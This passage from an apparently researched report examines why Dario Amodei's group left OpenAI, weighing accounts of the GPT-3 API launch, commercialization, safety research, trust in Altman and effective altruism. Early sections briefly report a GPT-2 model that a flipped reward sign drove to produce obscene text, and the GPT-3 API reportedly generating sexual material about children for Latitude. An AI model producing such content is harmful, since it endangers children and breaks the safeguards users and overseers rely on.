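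Hao therefore has the main facts right: a sign was flipped, the output was obscene, and it happened overnight. But the flipped sign is only half of the explanation, because without the second reversal the researchers would probably have woken up to nonsense. The model was a version of GPT-2, not a larger successor, and its 774 million parameters were about half the 1,558 million of the full model described in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

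The episode gives some support to the group's wider worries, because a small mistake can make a system that has learned what people dislike produce exactly that. But it happened in an experiment, and Ziegler and colleagues drew a modest lesson from it. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

### How GPT-3 became a product

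According to *Empire of AI*, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He reasoned that the lead over other labs would give his researchers time to make the models safe.

OpenAI seems to have started the API without any plan to sell it. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis on how AI labs share their research, draws on an interview with an OpenAI insider given the pseudonym Cameron. Cameron said that researchers set up the API in about January 2020 so that more colleagues could try the large models, because the company learned more about a model when more people used it. Staff soon saw that it might be good enough to sell. Cameron said the agreement with Microsoft gave them "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and that a product would also be good for the relationship. This bears on the earlier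 dispute because it shows that at least one insider felt the deal as a mild inducement to commercialise rather than a command.

The researchers were trying to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3. Cameron told Shevlane that they delayed the paper for months because of their concerns about AGI, then made it long and deliberately dull. It appeared in May 2020 without a company blog post. The API followed on 11 June and, as a product, needed publicity. Interest surged in the second half of July, when early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code.

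OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The money would pay for research, safety and policy work. Smaller businesses could use a model that was too large for them to run themselves. And the company could respond to misuse by cutting off customers, whereas it could not recall a published model. Brockman, who had written a year earlier that building a product "would mean changing our focus", co-wrote the announcement of OpenAI's first product.

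OpenAI first offered the GPT-3 API in a private beta. It reviewed each application before it could go live, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it, and threatened to cut off anyone who used the API for spam, harassment or deception. Shevlane thinks this gave OpenAI much finer control than it had with GPT-2, which it published in stages. The controls still failed in at least one grave case. Hao reports that the API later generated sexual material about children for a start-up called Latitude.

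These measures mostly addressed what customers might do. They did little about the danger that a successful product would draw other companies into a race, or about code that might alter itself. Hao writes that the safety team kept asking for stronger controls after the launch and that its colleagues largely overruled it. In September, OpenAI agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, according to the company, as quoted in the forum post *How should OpenAI communicate*. The 2019 announcement had led people to expect this, and the agreement does not show that OpenAI was unable to refuse.

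Hagey finds plenty of evidence that safety divided the two sides, but also personal slights and power struggles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, which summarizes her 2026 article, not *The Optimist*. The API dispute involved some of each. Roose reports that during the private beta, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers and later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. The longer list might simply have been a later one.

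Each side turned out to be partly right about the danger of copying. Shevlane notes that volunteers reproduced GPT-2 within months, but by February 2022 the best attempt by EleutherAI, a group trying to build an open copy of GPT-3, was still about nine times smaller than the original. OpenAI had kept control of GPT-3, but the release had drawn attention to the idea behind it. Hao reports that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into large language models and led researchers at Google and Meta to ask their companies to do so too, though most executives held back until ChatGPT appeared.

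### Safety research that became the product

In *Gods and Demons*, Hao writes that scaling laws, code generation and RLHF, which brought OpenAI much of its commercial success, all "had begun as AI safety projects". This claim is awkward for Amodei's group, though the evidence for it is much better for some of the three than for others.

RLHF fits best, because Amodei's safety researchers developed it. But its inventors saw early on that it would also make AI more useful. In the 2017 paper that introduced the method, Paul Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues emphasised that it could solve complex tasks with little human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues called their work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". With only 5,000 human comparisons, they trained a model whose descriptive writing raters preferred to the original model's 86 percent of the time, a result relevant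 to any company selling generated text. In June 2020 OpenAI was already telling API customers that they could improve results with human feedback.

Scaling laws are a more doubtful case. People who cared about safety discovered them, and forecasting what larger models will do helps people prepare for them. But Amodei's 2017 essay was about what makes machines intelligent, and Sutskever wanted to scale up the models for his own reasons. It is more accurate to call this research by safety-minded people than a safety project. Code generation has the weakest support, because Hao lists it in that chapter without describing how it began. She reports that GPT-3's coding ability frightened the safety staff, but this does not show that they set out to create it.

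Ellen, who says that his essay is not a balanced analysis, goes further and argues that Amodei's circle sped up dangerous technology in the name of safety. Hao disputes the reply that somebody else would soon have built the same thing, because even in Silicon Valley nobody else put unlimited money into scaling before ChatGPT. Her account of the interest at Google and DeepMind suggests that others would have built it, but probably some years later.

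Another defence is that waiting creates a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving and the eventual jump in ability is larger and more sudden. Christiano, quoted by Ellen, thinks in hindsight that this effect was real, and guesses that it outweighed the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. Ellen answers that buying more chips also leads manufacturers to make more.

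Amodei's group helped build the models but objected to releasing them early. That position was consistent, but it depended on the group having a say over release. Microsoft supplied the ten thousand chips Amodei wanted for GPT-3 as part of its investment, so he could not have built the model without the partner whose claims on the technology threatened the group's say over its release.

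## Why Amodei's group left, according to the books and the people involved

By late 2020 Amodei had a great deal of influence over OpenAI's models but much less over the company. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a July 2025 profile based on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors, reports that OpenAI gave him 50 to 60 percent of its computing power to build GPT-3. Other people decided when to release models, how to deploy them, how to handle personnel and how to present the company. "Many of those things," Amodei said, "are not things that you control just by training the models."

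### The exit

While the pandemic kept OpenAI's staff at home, a group formed around Amodei that wanted to start its own company. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. According to Hagey and Berber Jin's 2026 article, republished in To Vima, Amodei answered that he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Hagey does not say how Altman replied. Daniela, by then vice president of safety and policy, led the exit negotiations.

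Amodei was asking for a lot when he demanded to report to the board. An executive who answers to the board is more or less the chief executive's equal, and only a year earlier he had agreed to report to Altman. One of the directors was Karnofsky, Amodei's brother-in-law, which probably made the idea less attractive to Altman. The demand would make sense if Amodei did not trust what Altman told him, because he could then have taken disagreements to the directors himself. His refusal to work with Brockman had separate causes, the dismissals of 2017 and the fight over the language project. Amodei may also have already decided to leave and named terms he expected Altman to reject.

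In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Hagey's summary doesn't make clear whether he meant the mix inside one company or across the industry. Big Technology mentions a memo on "M" and "P" companies, presumably the same one, among the long documents on values that some colleagues found inspiring and others heavy-handed.

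The memo is useful evidence because Amodei wrote it before Anthropic had anything to sell. He did not object in principle to selling AI, since he gave it a quarter of the mix, but he evidently thought OpenAI had the balance wrong.

OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on 29 December. The company wrote that he and a handful of colleagues had told it their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". It credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research alongside Sutskever, the kind of recognition he had complained of not getting. Altman wished the group well. At an earlier staff meeting, Amodei had thanked Altman and told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI.

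Polite words at a negotiated exit are weak evidence of what anyone felt. The remark about product development is more informative because it is a reason given at the time, which OpenAI attributed to the people who were leaving.

Those people included Jack Clark, the policy director, and Chris Olah, who studied what goes on inside neural networks. Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, also left. Hagey writes that nearly a dozen employees had left with the Amodeis within weeks of the memo.

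### Hao's explanation and Hagey's

In *Gods and Demons*, Hao writes that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other OpenAI executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilization. She connects this disagreement to their distrust of Altman. Many executives are vague about a deal or tell people what they want to hear, and Amodei might have tolerated that at another company. But according to Hao, he thought such behaviour was immoral in the head of a company building AGI and could endanger humanity.

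This explains fairly well why he reacted so strongly to conduct that others at OpenAI tolerated. It is also close to how Amodei would like to explain himself. Much of what Hao reports about his motives must have come from him or people who took his side.

Hao's report that the siblings spoke of "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse" has the same limitation, and readers get it second-hand. The words are also stronger than an accusation of lying, because gaslighting means making someone doubt their own memory or judgement. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, presents the remarks as criticism that the Amodeis made after leaving, although Hao's passage concerns events before they left. If they talked this way in 2019 or 2020, the remarks are good evidence of why they left, but if they began in 2021, the remarks could partly reflect bitterness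 after falling out with their employer.

Amodei distrusted Altman before Anthropic existed, since he compiled his private memos on Altman while working at OpenAI. Semafor reports that some board members took the staff's memos, including Amodei's and Sutskever's, as proof that they could not trust Altman in his role. It does not date Amodei's memos or quote from them.

In the 2026 article, Hagey writes that Amodei and his co-founders left over concerns about safety, but she also cites "personal wounds that have never healed" and jockeying over power and credit. Her evidence is the quarrels over Brockman, the promotion, the Obama meeting and the staff reviews, along with the terms Amodei gave Altman at the end, which, as she reports them, do not mention safety. She also describes a faction nicknamed "the pandas" after the panda outfit Amodei wore to his sister's wedding. Big Technology attributes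 the name to his love of pandas and says that the two factions came to dislike each other intensely.

The emphasis on power and credit comes from the article and shouldn't be attributed to *The Optimist*. A chapter-by-chapter summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, lists Amodei's departure among the counterpoints to Altman's vision of progress. It also says that Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder that Karnofsky led, gave OpenAI $30 million and placed him on OpenAI's board. This account is more about ideas and institutions than hurt feelings. The book's passages on Altman's avoidance of conflict are closer to the article. A third-party summary is weak evidence of what a book leaves out, so *The Optimist* may well say more about personal grievances than the summary does.

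### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has become steadily more hostile to OpenAI in his public explanations for leaving. In a July 2023 interview, published in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said that his group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scaling alone would not give a model good values, so safety needed separate work. He also said that the members of the group trusted one another and wanted to work together, and he did not criticize Altman.

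Amodei was more pointed in November 2024, when he denied that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or commercialization, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. "I was involved in commercialization," he said. He said the real issue was how to bring powerful AI into the world in a way that was cautious, honest and deserving of trust, with safety as more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He thought it was very unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust.

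By early 2025 Amodei was criticising OpenAI's leaders directly. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said they had accepted the case for scaling, but that his group did not feel they took seriously the need to build the technology safely. That July he told Big Technology that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy, and that anyone working for an insincere leader is "just contributing to something bad".

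Amodei gave his clearest answer in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang. In the transcript, published as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said the two sides did disagree about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", because people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he saw dishonesty and could not trust people whose values were not what they claimed. Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026) quotes part of the same answer.

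These statements are mostly compatible. Someone can think his employers neglect safety, put up with it for a while, and leave when he decides they are not sincere about it. But the emphasis has clearly moved from his group's beliefs to Altman's faults, and the change suits Anthropic. Hagey reports that the company's internal brand strategy presents it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei has compared OpenAI to tobacco companies. In 2023 Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI. By the time he spoke to Chang, it was worth nearly a trillion dollars and was competing with OpenAI for the same customers. The private memos show that he did not invent his distrust to benefit Anthropic, but they cannot show that it outweighed his other reasons for leaving in 2020.

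Other founders have said less. Clark told Big Technology that the group spent half its time trying to convince other people at OpenAI of its views and half working. This supports Amodei's complaint about fruitless argument, but a group that kept losing reasonable debates could have said the same. Daniela Amodei gives a warmer reason in *Inside Anthropic* (2026), Chang's documentary about the company, saying that she and Dario had "always really wanted to do something big together". That may also be part of the reason, since anger at OpenAI might not fully explain why the siblings started a company together.

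### What OpenAI's side has said

Some people at OpenAI thought Amodei's focus on safety was a way to control the whole company, according to Big Technology. Their suspicion fits his demand to report to the board and Sutskever's sworn recollection that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research, but it does not show that his concern about safety was insincere. Someone who believes a careless release could be catastrophic will naturally want a say over releases, which requires power within the company.

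An OpenAI spokesperson made a related point in a statement to Big Technology, saying that the benefits of AI should not be reserved for people who think it is too dangerous for others to build. The spokesperson added that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had since become standard in the industry, including at Anthropic. The criticism is fair, but it does not address the accusation of dishonesty. Altman could have misled people about those decisions in 2019 even if Anthropic later copied every one of them.

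Altman and Brockman have been more reserved. The documentary quotes Altman as saying that despite his differences with Anthropic, "I mostly trust them as a company", which is generous to a rival but doesn't explain what happened in 2020. Brockman told Stratechery that daily life at OpenAI was much like that at other companies, where someone is upset because a colleague "didn't include them in the meeting", except that the stakes were so high. He was talking about the 2023 crisis, and although his description would also fit the Obama episode, it would be unfair to treat it as his account of Amodei's departure.

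### Where the accounts conflict

| Possible cause | Hao | Hagey's 2026 article | Amodei | OpenAI and people there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A basic disagreement about catastrophic risk | A real cause, among others | A real disagreement, but not enough by itself | Altman said in 2020 that the focus on safety had "never been stronger" |
| Commercialization | Amodei wanted fast development and slow adoption | Amodei's ideal was 25% market | Not the reason; how it was done mattered | The leavers planned less product work |
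| Trust in Altman | Central, because of the danger to humanity | Conflicting promises and a disputed accusation | The deciding cause, as he told it in 2026 | Altman says he is honest |
| Control and credit | Both camps wanted control of AGI | Important, along with personal injury | Some decisions were out of his hands; little on credit | Some saw safety as his route to control |

Amodei's account of the Microsoft deal contradicts Hao's less than it seems to. He told Fridman there had been many questions about how to do the deal. Hao's account is about what Altman failed to disclose, and Amodei could have welcomed the investment and still resented learning its terms late.

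His denial about commercialization is harder to reconcile with Hao's book. She attributes to him the view that companies should accelerate AI development while "throttling AI adoption", and selling GPT-3 through an API encouraged adoption. He answers that he helped build and commercialize the model, but people often work on products whose timing they opposed. The memo and the reason OpenAI relayed in December 2020 also suggest that the balance between products and research mattered to the group. His denial is probably accurate if he means the group didn't object to making money, but too strong if he means commerce had little to do with their leaving. By 2024 he had a motive to make the stronger claim, because Anthropic was selling its own models and had taken billions from Amazon and Google.

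Amodei has not really denied Hagey's claims about power and credit. He told Fridman in 2024, well before her article, that he found questions of drama "profoundly uninteresting", and he dismissed them again in 2026. Power is hard to separate from safety in this dispute, since whoever decides when to release a model also decides how safe it has to be. Credit is easier to separate, because the equal publicity with Brockman and Sutskever that Amodei obtained in 2019 would not have made any model safer. Hagey therefore seems right that some of the quarrel was about standing.

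### Effective altruism and the two camps

Hao also traces the split to effective altruism, a movement that many of OpenAI's safety staff belonged to early on. She explains it through expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Her example is a 2013 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, who argued that a graduate could do more good by getting rich and giving the money away than by working for a charity. The calculation, whose numbers Hao calls arbitrary, assumes that the donor pays for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half of the good the graduate would have done there would have happened anyway. The donor then does 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good.

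The same method makes even a small chance of human extinction look enormously important, because the loss is so large. It also makes an executive's dishonesty look more serious. If someone believes that Altman's conduct adds even slightly to the chance of catastrophe, that addition outweighs almost any ordinary benefit of staying on good terms with him.

Amodei had ties to the movement, and told Chang that he had advised Open Philanthropy in its early days on biology and health in the developing world. But much of the growth Hao describes came after the founders resigned in 2020. Funding for AI safety research linked to the movement passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. The boom cannot explain why the founders left, though it helps explain how Anthropic found recruits and early investors, including the later disgraced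 Sam Bankman-Fried, whom Amodei says he kept off the board.

Hao argues more broadly that Doomers, who warn about AGI, and Boomers, who want to hurry it along, are "preaching from the same bible". Both treat AGI as more or less inevitable, look to the distant future, and claim the moral authority to control its development themselves. The history of Amodei's group gives her argument a good deal of support. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* covers eight OpenAI collaborators who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, most of whom had worked directly on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3. Clark told Big Technology that the strangest thing about Anthropic's early days was "how inevitable so much of it felt".

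But a belief in AGI that both sides shared cannot by itself explain why they separated. It could even make the quarrel worse, because if AGI is coming anyway, the rules its builders follow and the honesty of the people in charge matter more. Amodei's belief was also somewhat less religious than Hao suggests. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was perhaps 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within a few years. He also said that in 2019 his group had predicted models that would earn billions of dollars and help write code within about five years, and that prediction came true.

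The best reply to Hao concerns control. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI, Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He says he wants a "race to the top" in which rivals copy good safety practices, and that he does not care who wins. He told Fridman that nobody can trust AI companies, including his own, to keep voluntary promises without outside oversight. He also asked for regulation, which people who want to keep a technology to themselves do not usually do. He says that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, partly to avoid setting off a race. If so, Anthropic gave up a large commercial opportunity for a reason that OpenAI's leaders had not accepted with GPT-3.

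This reply answers the charge that Amodei wants a monopoly better than the charge that he wants to be among the few who set the terms. He told Chang that the trustworthy companies should together force the untrustworthy ones to adopt the same standards, and he was fairly sure that Anthropic was one of the trustworthy ones. Now that he runs a company, he also faces some of OpenAI's old problems. In February 2026, he admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).
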